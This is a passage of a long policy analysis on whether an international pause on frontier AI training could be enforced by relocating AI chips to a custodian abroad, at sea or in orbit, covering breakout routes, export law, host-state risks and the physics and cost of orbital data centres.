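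Hidden chips are therefore much less dangerous if the pause begins while a dangerous system is still a long research programme away. If someone already knows how to build one, a few weeks of training may be enough. 2001zhaozhao, a user in the thread on Anthropic's figures, thinks the figures show that covert projects would be easier than the AI Futures Project assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov is less sure, because the answer depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. Nesov is probably right, but nobody can measure that amount without training the model.

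### Training across scattered sites

A state that hid its chips in many small groups would have trouble using them together. In distributed training, each site works on its own share of the data and exchanges results over connections much slower than those inside a data centre, so chips spend more time waiting or each training step improves the model less. Either problem has much the same effect as lowering u in the formula. If u fell from 40% to 10%, the 101,000 hidden chips would need nearly four months for a 10^26 run instead of 29 days, which might still be quick enough.

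The draft treaty originally limited the computing power of unmonitored groups of chips but not their memory. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why the institute changed this. A simulator built for the post, which extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks, suggested that a state might be able to train a strong model on a network of small sites, each under the limit, and deny everything if one was found. The institute then added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of such a network and requires five times as many sites. The state would need tens of thousands of them, with technicians visiting each one, and the post considers it impossible to guarantee that none of those people would talk.

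That assumes the chips are in tiny groups. A state hiding ten sites of 10,000 chips would need far fewer technicians and could train efficiently within each site, so the memory limit would do little to stop it unless inspectors found the sites.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, from Astral Codex Ten, puts the largest successful training run on scattered hardware at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that run used proper AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could use in secret.

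But 0.1% is a thousandfold gap, and better algorithms could close it. At Barnett's slowest rate of progress, a threefold gain each year, a run the size of the largest scattered one would match today's frontier models in a little over six years. At his fastest rate, sixtyfold, it would take less than two. Barnett suggests that governments could lower the size limit, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic or rely on intelligence agencies, though he concedes that a competent adversary might avoid detection by the internet providers.

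### Making or buying new chips

Governments could stop the supply of new chips at several points that depend on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and that only ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. If the threshold for a dangerous model fell far enough, simpler chips from a smaller factory might suffice, but they expect even that factory to be easier to detect than a data centre.

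An open breakout is harder to prevent. A state with chip factories on its own soil could expel the inspectors and restart production. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese AI chip production would be only 1 to 4% of American companies' production in 2025 and 1 to 2% in 2026. But the world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, most of them American designs, and 1% of that is about 130,000. So even at the bottom of IFP's range, a year of Chinese production would exceed the 101,000 hidden chips in the example. This assumes that China could keep importing equipment and memory, which other governments would try to stop.

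If chip production continued during a pause, leaks would probably grow with it. The amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the world added about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as the earlier extrapolation suggests, losing track of 1% of them would put 300,000 in unknown hands.

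The breakout owner could also buy chips from other countries or from smugglers. To prevent this, sellers would have to know who their customers were, as they already do to some extent. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers in January 2026 to check the identity of their customers, and of their customers' customers, as part of a policy that allowed certain chips to go to China. A pause would need similar rules in every country that made or resold chips.

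The route is closed if no party could restart production, or divert or buy enough chips, before the others responded. Merely stopping work at the factories may not be enough. Restarting would involve some delay, because an advanced chip takes several months to make. But Scher and colleagues' estimate of a decade or more to rebuild assumes that governments have decommissioned both the factories and the existing chips. Ending production would also limit what hidden chips could do, since chips wear out. If they last only about five years in heavy use, a secret project with 0.5% of the world's chips could not finish the 7.8-year run in the table without replacements.

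### Needing less computing power

The four routes so far add chips to N, but an owner can also reduce C with better methods. This changes the longest times in the table most. If methods were improving quickly, an owner facing a 7.8-year run could finish sooner by waiting and then training with the better methods. Epoch AI uses a similar calculation to estimate the longest training run worth doing.

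Suppose the computation a model needs falls by a factor of *a* each year, and the run would take T years if it started today. An owner that waits t years before starting will finish after t + T/a^t years. It finishes soonest if it waits until the run would take 1/ln(a) years. With threefold yearly progress, an owner facing a 7.8-year run should wait about two years and then train for 11 months, finishing after 2.9 years. With sixtyfold progress, it would finish after 1.1 years. The calculation assumes that the owner learns of every improvement and that progress continues at its old pace, both of which a pause would try to prevent.

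One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argues in the comments that if researchers can keep talking freely, they will probably discover and publish an algorithm that can produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wants security clearances for advanced AI research and criminal penalties for spreading the results. Another commenter replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, so small groups are unlikely to find such an algorithm on their own. A third argues that even if secrecy worked, both governments would learn of the discovery if American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, and each could use it without the other knowing.

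If the 90% figure is roughly right, relocation would also help here by removing the chips researchers need for large experiments. But the figure is one commenter's estimate, and the AI Futures Project lists the effect of limiting large experiments among the questions it wants studied. Relocation would not stop researchers from finding an algorithm with a few hundred permitted chips, or with pencil and paper.

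A treaty limit also becomes harder to write as training needs less computation. A ceiling of 10^26 operations would permit stronger models every year. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This accounts for better algorithms in that stage. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A state could obey a limit on loss and still train a much more capable model.

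An owner that kept its best model's weights could continue training that model, and C would then include only the additional operations. Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes train models this way already.

The old model could also help with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much of this kind of help Anthropic gets from its own models. According to AP (2026), it found that the company develops AI about twice as fast as it did a year earlier. Outsiders can't check this finding properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR considers much of that evidence open to several interpretations.

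Barnett worries most about a model that can automate AI research, because it could drive rapid progress through inference alone. A state might then need only a modest number of chips to greatly reduce the compute required for its later training run. Since nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a model, the only dependable safeguard would be to start the pause before anyone trained one that capable. If someone already has, governments would have to monitor inference too, including on small clusters that a limit on training would not cover.

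### The conditions together

For the pause to hold, the quickest combination of routes must take longer than detection plus response.

| Route | What would close it | What relocation supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Retaking the chips | Seizure, transport and reinstallation take too long, even for a single site | Distance, if the site is hard to take |
| Using them remotely | Only the custodian can switch the chips on or give them work, and no outside provider rents out enough others | Nothing, unless the custodian has real control |
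| Residual stock | Permitted and hidden chips together are too few to finish a dangerous run in time | Removal of the chips that owners declare |
| New chips | No party can restart factories, divert output or buy enough chips in time | Nothing |
| Less computing power | Parties restrict research, keep no model that greatly shortens the path, and tighten chip limits as methods improve | Fewer chips for large experiments |

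Relocation alone does not fully meet any of these conditions. Its effect depends heavily on how much computation a dangerous model needs. The chips on American soil, 72% of the world's total, could in principle do 10^26 operations in about five hours. If the United States sent away all but 101,000 hidden chips, the same run would take 29 days, far less than the one-year minimum in the September proposal. Sending the other chips somewhere more distant or better defended would not make that run take any longer.

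For a run of 10^28 operations, the same handover would increase the time needed from about 20 days to 7.8 years, or to 2.9 years if methods improved threefold each year. Retaking the relocated chips might then be the quickest way to break out, so their location and who could reach them would matter a great deal.

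## Could the chips be held in another country or at sea?

A custodian that kept the chips on Earth could store them switched off, run them in a host state's data centre, or run them on a floating or underwater platform. These options differ widely in cost and in how soon someone who took the chips could start training.

Crated chips need only a dry building with a steady temperature, guards, and a little electricity for climate control and alarms. They don't need a cooling system or a network, and leaving both out would be safer because a thief could not then train on the chips on site.

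Chips that keep running need nearly everything their old data centre had. The new building must supply the same amount of electricity and carry away the heat, usually with liquid piped to each rack. It also needs fibre links to customers, and technicians, because some of its thousands of parts are always failing. The customers can be far away, because exchanging a signal with a data centre 4,000 kilometres away takes about 40 milliseconds, according to figures Microsoft published for its underwater tests, and a chatbot user wouldn't notice that delay. A platform at sea has the same needs, but seawater does most of the cooling, and someone has to bring power and data out to it.

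A small neutral country could store the world's chips but would not have enough electricity to run them all. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a data centre in New York State with 100 megawatts of computing equipment, equal to about 130,000 H100s. At that ratio, the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would fill 155 such sites and draw 15.5 gigawatts, or about 136 terawatt-hours a year. Switzerland generates about 70 terawatt-hours a year. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, so the real figure for the world's chips would be higher. If the stock has since passed 50 million, it would need about 340 terawatt-hours a year. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the Gulf monarchies together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023.

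### Moving a 100-megawatt site

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. They consider that size too small for frontier training today, though at the speeds assumed earlier, its 130,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 22 days. The model uses Nvidia's GB200 system, which puts 72 chips in a liquid-cooled rack weighing about 1.4 tonnes, and a site would hold roughly 700 racks.

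Nobody seems to have published an estimate for moving such a site, so this one is rough. Technicians would shut down the machines, drain the coolant, disconnect thousands of cables and crate the racks, which might take a month. The load would weigh about 1,000 tonnes. Ten or so large cargo aircraft could deliver it within days, while a ship might take six weeks. Reinstallation might take four months, based on the 122 days xAI needed for its first 100,000 chips in Memphis. The move would take about six months in total if a suitable building were waiting.

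Other countries usually would not have a site ready for the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new site takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany, and then about another year to reach full capacity. They also find that Europe's major AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than the campus at New Carlisle, so European hosts would have little spare capacity.

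| What happens to the chips | Time out of use | Lost income | Cost of the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage for the whole pause | Indefinite | Up to $2.4 billion a year | A warehouse |
| Move to a host building that is ready | About 6 months | About $1.2 billion | Rent |
| Storage while the host builds | 22 to 42 months, then a gradual restart | $4.4 to $8.4 billion | $0.8 to $1.1 billion |

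The income figures come from the model's estimate that a new site earns nearly $200 million a month, assuming each chip rents for $10 an hour. Older chips would earn less. The building costs are 20 to 30% of Lake Mariner's $3.8 billion, the share that would typically go on things other than computing equipment. Freight and labour would probably add tens of millions of dollars, which is small compared with the lost income.

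These losses are much larger than the roughly $550 million that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for a one-year delay. Their figure is for a site that opens late. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so a delay postpones the largest bill as well as the income. At the model's 6% discount rate, receiving $10 billion of value a year late costs about $570 million, which explains nearly all of their estimate. An owner whose chips are already paid for and in storage can't postpone that bill. It might recover some of the income later if the chips were still in good condition and nobody had made better ones, but that would be unlikely after a pause of decades.

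Owners would therefore want to keep their chips running at home until the host was ready. If they did, the breakout risk would remain for the first two to four years of the pause. Moving the chips into storage first would remove them within weeks but cost billions of dollars per site.

Another drawback of storage is that it could keep the chips working for longer. The model uses a four-year replacement cycle, partly because newer chips outperform older ones, but a stock in constant use would also shrink as chips wore out. Chips in a dry warehouse might still work, and still be a breakout risk, after ten years.

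Bringing the chips back would take about as long as moving them out, or less if the owner flew back only the racks it needed first. Transport and reinstallation might therefore add a few months to breakout time.

### The host state and its neighbours

Chips in another country are subject to its laws. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that a host government may be able to compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates, and that even a close ally's laws may conflict with American interests. A host can also expropriate foreign property, which international law generally allows for a public purpose if the state pays compensation. An owner who objects can go to arbitration, but a tribunal would probably award money years later, and by then the host could have trained any model it wanted on the chips.

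A nearby country might attack the site instead. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Fire-suppression systems then caused water damage, and Iranian state media claimed the Bahrain site had supported American military operations. Brookings concludes that no agreement with a host can guarantee the physical safety of the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover. At that rate, insuring the equipment from one 100-megawatt site would cost about $150 million.

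Capturing a data centre would threaten a pause more than bombing it, because bombing does not give the attacker any training capacity. The threat is greater if the chips are running. Troops who took a working site with its staff and power supply could start training there, whereas troops who took a warehouse would first have to move and install the chips. A site far from every great power would be harder to capture than Plan A's sites in Mongolia and Canada, which are close to great powers.

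Distance would not protect the chips from political pressure. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* lists occasions when the United States has pushed its allies to comply, including threats over chip controls on China and secondary sanctions over trade with Iran. A host that relied on the United States for its defence, or on China to buy its exports, might give the chips back without being attacked.

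### US export law

Redwood Research explains that taking controlled chips out of the United States counts as an export even if nobody sells them. The president can change the export controls without congressional approval. Under a separate emergency powers law, the president can also block transactions with foreigners after declaring an unusual threat from abroad. A president who supported relocation could therefore license the shipments quickly, but a successor could stop any that had not yet left.

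Making private owners give up their chips would be harder. According to Redwood Research, a president can't seize private property without Congress's consent, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed it have expired. This counts against a Plan A reader's suggestion that existing law would let the government take control. The government could block relocation with an executive order, but would probably need new legislation to relocate the chips.

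Whether the chips need an export licence also depends on their destination. In January 2026 the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), but a rule that took effect on 19 November goes by country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule requires licences for three groups of countries, including a group under US arms embargoes that contains China. It also requires them for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there will divert chips. In those five countries, the rule exempts qualifying recipients with headquarters in the United States. A neutral custodian could hardly have its headquarters there, so it would need a licence to receive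 chips in Singapore, while an American cloud company might not.

The controls also cover who uses the chips. Under the November rule, a data centre in a third country needs a licence if it provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop customers from using remote access to get round the limits on shipments. Its earlier guidance, described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), applies the licence requirement for the chips themselves to Chinese companies wherever they are located. If a custodian ran American chips for customers on both sides, it would need Washington's permission to serve the Chinese ones. Unless a treaty exempted the custodian, the United States would keep legal power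 over the use of chips it had supposedly given up.

### The Gulf deals and pooled chips

The American chip deals with Gulf states in May 2025 raised the question of what a host country might do with foreign-owned chips. The United Arab Emirates would reportedly receive the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies, all on one planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* calculates that the campus could eventually hold 2.5 million B200 chips, or about 6 million H100-equivalents. It warns that the Gulf states could freeze payments, turn to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips if AI became important enough to them. American officials might fear that a national project would combine every chip on the campus.

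*How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) recommends dividing the chips among several companies, because a government would struggle to nationalise separate data centres and join them together. It also recommends limiting the total, since division only reduces the risk. Division would help even less under custody, because keeping every host below 7,900 H100-equivalents, the limit given earlier for a run of 10^26 operations, would take more than 2,500 hosts. For a run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations, 170 hosts would be enough, but that is still most of the countries in the world.

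Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider the threat to withhold future chips the strongest way to hold a host to its promises, because chips last only three to five years. A pause that stopped production would remove that threat, since there would be no new chips to withhold. Brookings also expects hosts to gain leverage over time, because moving a data centre out is expensive. But chips in storage would be cheaper to move, and the host would have less reason to keep them because it would lose less income and fewer jobs if they left.

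### Digital embassies

A digital embassy is a data centre in one country that operates under another country's law. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) traces the idea to Estonia, which suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 and signed an agreement in 2017 to keep copies of essential government records in Luxembourg. Monaco made a similar agreement in 2021. These treaties give the premises embassy-like protection, so the host's officials may not enter without permission.

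Other countries have tried to do this through their own legislation. Bahrain allows foreign law to govern designated cloud services. A draft law in Saudi Arabia would create three kinds of hub, ranging from private sites governed entirely by the guest country's law to shared sites where that law covers only the guest's workloads. Legislation is quicker than a treaty, but the host can presumably repeal it without the guest country's agreement.

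The digital embassy model gives control to the wrong party for a pause. It is designed to let the guest control its data and computing from abroad, and the World Economic Forum recommends that guests be able to move their workloads elsewhere at any time. If American chips sat in an American digital embassy, the host would have no right to enter and stop a forbidden training run. A relocation treaty could use the same kind of protected premises, but it would have to give them to the custodian and keep out both the owner and the host.

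Even then, the protection would depend on the host's willingness to respect it. A warehouse of chips that could decide an AI race would also be a far greater temptation than the copies of records Estonia keeps in Luxembourg, which nobody there has much reason to steal.

### Floating and underwater data centres

Microsoft ran the best-documented test of servers at sea. In June 2018 it lowered a steel cylinder, about as long as a large shipping container, to the seabed off Orkney, 36 metres down. The cylinder held 864 servers in dry nitrogen. When Microsoft raised it two years later, the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. Its engineers think the main reasons were the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into the equipment.

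This design has some advantages for a custodian. Microsoft planned for up to five years without maintenance, so nobody would need regular access to the chips, and a thief would have to bring lifting equipment and work in plain view. But the module drew only 240 kilowatts, about as much as two of the GB200 racks, so replacing a single 100-megawatt site would take more than 400 modules. Microsoft has since given up the idea. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that the head of the company's data-centre operations said the test had worked but that she was not building subsea data centres anywhere.

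Chinese companies have continued to build underwater data centres. HiCloud opened a commercial one off Hainan in 2023, according to the University of Georgia's *China Opens World's First Wind-Powered Underwater Data Center*. Another, off Shanghai, is powered directly by an offshore wind farm. Zhang (2026) reports in *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* that engineers carried its cabin 220 kilometres by sea and lowered it onto steel piles at ten centimetres a minute.

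Reports conflict on how large the Shanghai site is. Zhang wrote in February that a first phase of 2.3 megawatts was running, out of a planned 24. Tom's Hardware's *China says 'world's first' offshore wind-powered underwater data center* later reported full operation at 24 megawatts. But China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026), published after the official opening in May, still called 24 megawatts the planned capacity, so Tom's Hardware may have reported the planned figure. China Daily also reports that seawater cooling reduces the site's electricity use by 22.8%.

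Floating data centres are at a similar stage. Nautilus, an American company, runs one on a barge at Stockton, California, and cools it with river water. DCD's *AI company to deploy 2.5MW at Nautilus Stockton floating data center* gives its capacity as 7 megawatts, while Marine News (2026) puts it at 10 to 12. Marine News also reports that buyers now mostly ask for 50 to 80 megawatts, and that a floating data centre can't just shut down and go to a shipyard for repairs.

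Several companies have designed larger floating data centers. ABS (2026), which certifies ships, has approved Samsung Heavy Industries' 200-megawatt design in principle and is reviewing a 50-megawatt version in more detail. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese shipping company partners with Turkish outfit* reports plans for a 73-megawatt ship by 2027, and the trade magazine Offshore describes a 30-megawatt barge from the Singaporean shipbuilder Seatrium.

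| Platform | Capacity | Status | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's second test | 0.24 MW | Ended in 2020 | Seabed off Orkney, UK |
| Nautilus barge | 7 to 12 MW | Built and in use | Port of Stockton, US |
| Shanghai underwater site | 2.3 MW confirmed, 24 MW planned | Operating | About 10 km off the Chinese coast |
| Seatrium barge | 30 MW | Concept | Beside a jetty |
| Japanese–Turkish ship | 73 MW | Planned for 2027 | In port |
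| Samsung Heavy Industries | 50 and 200 MW | Designs | None yet |

Running all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 would take about 78 vessels of Samsung's larger design, and nobody has built one. At today's sizes, vessels could keep at most a small part of that stock running.

### Coastal waters, flags and navies

Chips held offshore would often still be under the control of the nearest country. All the platforms used so far have been in some country's waters, because they depend on the shore for power, data or repairs. A state has sovereignty over the sea up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) from its coast, so China has as much authority over the Shanghai site as over a data centre in the city. Farther out, up to 200 nautical miles, the coastal state still has jurisdiction over fixed platforms built for economic purposes.

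A ship on the high seas is generally under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. Many shipowners register in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, none of which could defend a ship against a great power. All three have also signed agreements with the United States that speed up permission to board ships suspected of carrying material for weapons of mass destruction. Those agreements would not automatically cover AI chips, but they show how a naval power can get a flag state's consent in advance. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea leaves open whether ships in UN service may fly the UN flag, a flag that would suit a neutral custodian better. But the United States has never ratified the convention, and China rejected a 2016 ruling under it about the South China Sea.

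Running chips on the high seas would also be hard to sustain. A 100-megawatt ship with ordinary marine engines would burn around 500 tonnes of fuel a day, so whoever supplied the fuel could shut it down. Storing chips at sea would be far simpler. By weight, a few large container ships could carry all the world's AI chips, switched off and crated, and stay away from every coast. But a navy could capture an enormous amount of training capacity by seizing those few ships and towing them home, and the navies best able to protect them belong to the states most likely to want the chips.

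## Could the chips be held in orbit?

Chips would be harder to take back from orbit than from anywhere else a custodian could put them. A navy can tow a container ship home, but to recover chips from orbit, their owner would have to send up a spacecraft, match the satellite's speed of about 7.6 kilometres a second, take hold of it and bring it down through the atmosphere intact. Astronauts on the Space Shuttle retrieved two communications satellites this way in 1984, but the Shuttle retired in 2011 and nothing has replaced it for this job.

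But the owner might not need the chips back to use them. A satellite takes its instructions by radio or laser from a ground station, and anyone with the right encryption keys could load software onto the chips, send up a model and start a training run. A link of one gigabit per second would carry a terabyte of model weights up or down in a little over two hours. Putting chips in orbit makes them much harder for the owner to retake but doesn't prevent remote use, so whether orbital custody works depends on who controls the command link.

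### What a kilowatt of chips needs

An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment use about a kilowatt. A satellite has to be launched with its own power and cooling systems. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that works on the effects of advanced AI, estimates how much each part would weigh.

The satellites would fly about 550 kilometres up, in an orbit that follows the line between day and night, so their solar panels would be in sunlight about 95% of the time. A panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. Radiation wears out cheap silicon cells quickly. Forethought assumes they lose 8% of their output each year, so the array has to start with about one and a half times the capacity needed to still give full power after five years. With panels like those on Starlink, SpaceX's internet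 satellites, each kilowatt would need about 8 square metres of panel weighing 17.6 kilograms.

All that power ends up as heat, and in a vacuum the only way to lose heat is to radiate it as infrared light. Each square metre of a radiator's surface emits

P = εσT⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant and ε measures how well the surface emits (0.92 for the white paint Forethought assumes). A flat panel emits from both sides but also absorbs some heat from the Sun and the Earth. At 20°C it gets rid of a net 633 watts per square metre, and at 40°C it manages 866. Each kilowatt would therefore need about 1.6 square metres of radiator at the lower temperature, weighing 5.7 kilograms with its pipes and pumps.

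Tokos (2026), in a Brookings Institution commentary titled *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, is much more doubtful about cooling than Forethought. Tokos cites a calculation that a single orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators, or about 200,000 square metres. At Forethought's rate of cooling per square metre, that would be enough for a data centre of around 126 megawatts. The radiators would weigh about 720 tonnes, or five loads of Starship, the very large reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing. Tokos and Forethought may therefore agree about the physics.

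The main doubt is whether anyone can build radiators light enough. Forethought assumes radiators that shed 175 watts of heat per kilogram, but those on the International Space Station shed about 13, and nobody has flown the lighter kind at anywhere near this scale.

Radiation also harms the chips. It slowly builds up charge in the transistors until they fail, and single particles flip bits in memory. At 550 kilometres, a chip behind a centimetre of aluminium would receive about 750 rads in five years. When Google put one of its AI chips in a proton beam, memory errors first appeared at 2,000 rads, and the chip suffered no permanent damage up to 15,000. At 800 kilometres the dose is about ten times higher, and Forethought expects chips between there and 1,000 kilometres to start degrading within a year or two. Because of this radiation, a custodian could not easily make the chips safer from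 theft by putting them in a higher orbit.

Error-correcting memory repairs nearly all the flipped bits. Forethought estimates that between 0.01 and 0.1 errors per chip per year would get through, so 100,000 chips training together would have between 3 and 27 errors a day. That would be a nuisance, but clusters on the ground also have frequent faults. A Meta cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, about eight a day.

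Meta's technicians could replace the broken parts, but a chip that fails in orbit stays broken, and the panels and radiators that served it go to waste. Forethought assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year, so about 38% are gone after five years, and it adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips to allow for this. That is a heavy penalty for a company, but during a pause it is closer to an advantage, because the stock of working chips shrinks without anyone having to order its destruction.

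The stock of working chips wouldn't shrink fast enough to make the command link safe, since 12.6 million of the original 20.2 million H100-equivalents would still work after five years. But satellites like Starlink's last only about five years before they fall into the atmosphere and burn up. An owner that agreed to orbital custody would in effect agree to lose its chips within a few years, which makes orbit a poor choice for a government that wants them back if the pause ends.

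### Training across satellites

Forethought expects orbital data centres to begin with inference, because each request can run on one satellite. In training, the chips must exchange results at every step. Today's laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, far less than training clusters use. Google's Project Suncatcher would fly satellites within about a kilometre of each other to reach one or two terabits per second, which requires holding a dense formation and aiming the lasers very precisely. The company Starcloud has proposed docking modules of about 40 megawatts to a central spine so that cables could connect them, but nobody has tried to assemble anything like that in space.

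NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, argues the opposite: training will come first because it runs in batches and can tolerate the delay in reaching a satellite. Training can tolerate the delay between the ground and orbit, but exchanging data between satellites is the harder problem for a frontier model, and on that point Forethought has the better argument. Nvidia likewise presents its first rack for orbit as a machine for inference.

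The slow links between satellites could help a custodian limit training. If it spread the satellites hundreds of kilometres apart and gave them only low-bandwidth lasers, they could still serve customers but would be very poor at training together. Nobody could later run new cables between them, as engineers can in a data centre on the ground.

Slow links between satellites would protect the pause only if nobody could command more than a small part of the fleet. If the links held the chips to 1% of their peak speed instead of 40%, a party that controlled all 20.2 million could still finish a run of 10^26 operations in under six days, assuming that some training method worked across so many satellites.

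### Old racks and new hardware

A custodian could store today's data-centre racks in orbit but could not run them there. The racks depend on a building for power and cooling, and their designers did not have to allow for launch vibration, radiation, or plastics and glues that give off vapour in a vacuum.

Nvidia's experience suggests that data-centre hardware would need substantial changes to work in orbit. In December 2026 the company announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of its newest 72-chip rack for SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), engineers removed the cables, cut the rack to about a third of its size and weight, chose materials that give off little gas, and added radiation tolerance and fold-out radiators. The rack weighs about half a tonne, though that may not include the radiators and solar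 panels. The first launch is planned for 2027, but Nvidia has given no firm delivery date.

The chips themselves are less of a problem. Starcloud launched an H100 on a 60-kilogram test satellite in 2025. Technicians could presumably take pre-pause chips out of their racks and mount them on new boards for space, but they would have to do this for millions of chips of many different types, and somebody would have to build the satellites. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan 2026) reports that American regulators have licensed Starmind for up to a million satellites, which could carry 175 gigawatts of computing. At that average of 175 kilowatts per satellite, the chips that existed at the end of 2025 would need about 115,000 satellites, compared with the roughly 2,500 Starlinks that SpaceX launched that year.

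Storing the chips in orbit switched off would avoid most of this. They would need no large solar panels or radiators, and nobody could use them from the ground without a receiver wired to them. At the earlier estimate of 1,000 tonnes per 100-megawatt site, the load would be about 155,000 tonnes if the chips went up in their racks, and less if technicians stripped the racks first. The containers would still need thrusters and some power to avoid collisions. SpaceX's satellites each dodge other objects 35 to 40 times a year.

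Without the command link, an owner could regain these chips only by retrieving them, and it wouldn't need many for a large training run. 7,900 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^26 operations in a year, and they would weigh only about 60 tonnes in their racks. If Starship becomes able to land with heavy cargo, a few flights might be enough to bring them back.

### Cost, and what has flown

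Cost estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about rockets. The table compares the cost of one gigawatt of capacity over five years, excluding the chips. The Forethought figure is its total estimate minus the $25.6 billion it allows for computing hardware.

| Estimate | Launch price per kg | In orbit | On the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSDPI, satellites like today's | $1,600 | $135.6 billion | $16.6 billion |
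| NSDPI, with large technical advances | $30 | $15.4 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Forethought, cautious | $250 | $22.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Forethought, median | $100 | $9.4 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Forethought, optimistic | $50 | $4.7 billion | $12.0 billion |

Forethought puts the launch price in early 2026 at about $1,500 per kilogram and concludes that orbit would become competitive near $100, a price that would require each Starship to fly about ten times. In NSDPI, orbit becomes competitive only with an even lower launch price and better satellites, partly because its first estimate assumes sunlight only 60% of the time, although it describes the technology as operating in near-constant sunlight. NSDPI took its figures from a public model by Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space company Varda, who keeps revising it. By July 2026, the model put the cost at $51.1 billion in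 orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground, according to TechTarget.

TechTarget also cites a June 2026 paper in which Google's researchers put the cost of orbital power at about $14,700 per kilowatt per year, compared with $570 to $3,000 for an American data centre. The orbital cost would fall to around $810 if launch prices reached $200 per kilogram, which the researchers think is plausible by the mid-2030s.

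These comparisons apply to someone choosing where to put new capacity. Pre-pause chips already have buildings, power and cooling, so almost the whole cost of orbit would be extra. For 20 gigawatts, that would be roughly $190 billion even at Forethought's median, and about $2.7 trillion at NSDPI's higher figure.

Very little AI hardware has flown so far. Besides Starcloud's single H100, China launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025, and Forethought reports that the satellites have run Alibaba's language model Qwen3. NSDPI gives a speed of over 700 trillion operations per second for each satellite in the planned fleet. If the first 12 are that fast and the figure is for 8-bit operations, together they match about four H100s. The full fleet of 2,000 would match about 700.

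Companies have much larger plans. Jewett (2026), in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, reports that Google has booked a rocket for its satellites. Starcloud wants to fly 20 gigawatts, about what the world's chips would have needed at the end of 2025. It has raised $250 million, but Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, points out that it will struggle to book launches once SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028. Tokos complains that investors have valued SpaceX as if orbital data centres worked when nobody has shown that they do. That criticism still stood in December 2026. The Kyber Galaxy announcement shows that serious engineers are working on the problem, but the rack has not flown, so it does not show that orbital data centres work.

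### Five thousand launches

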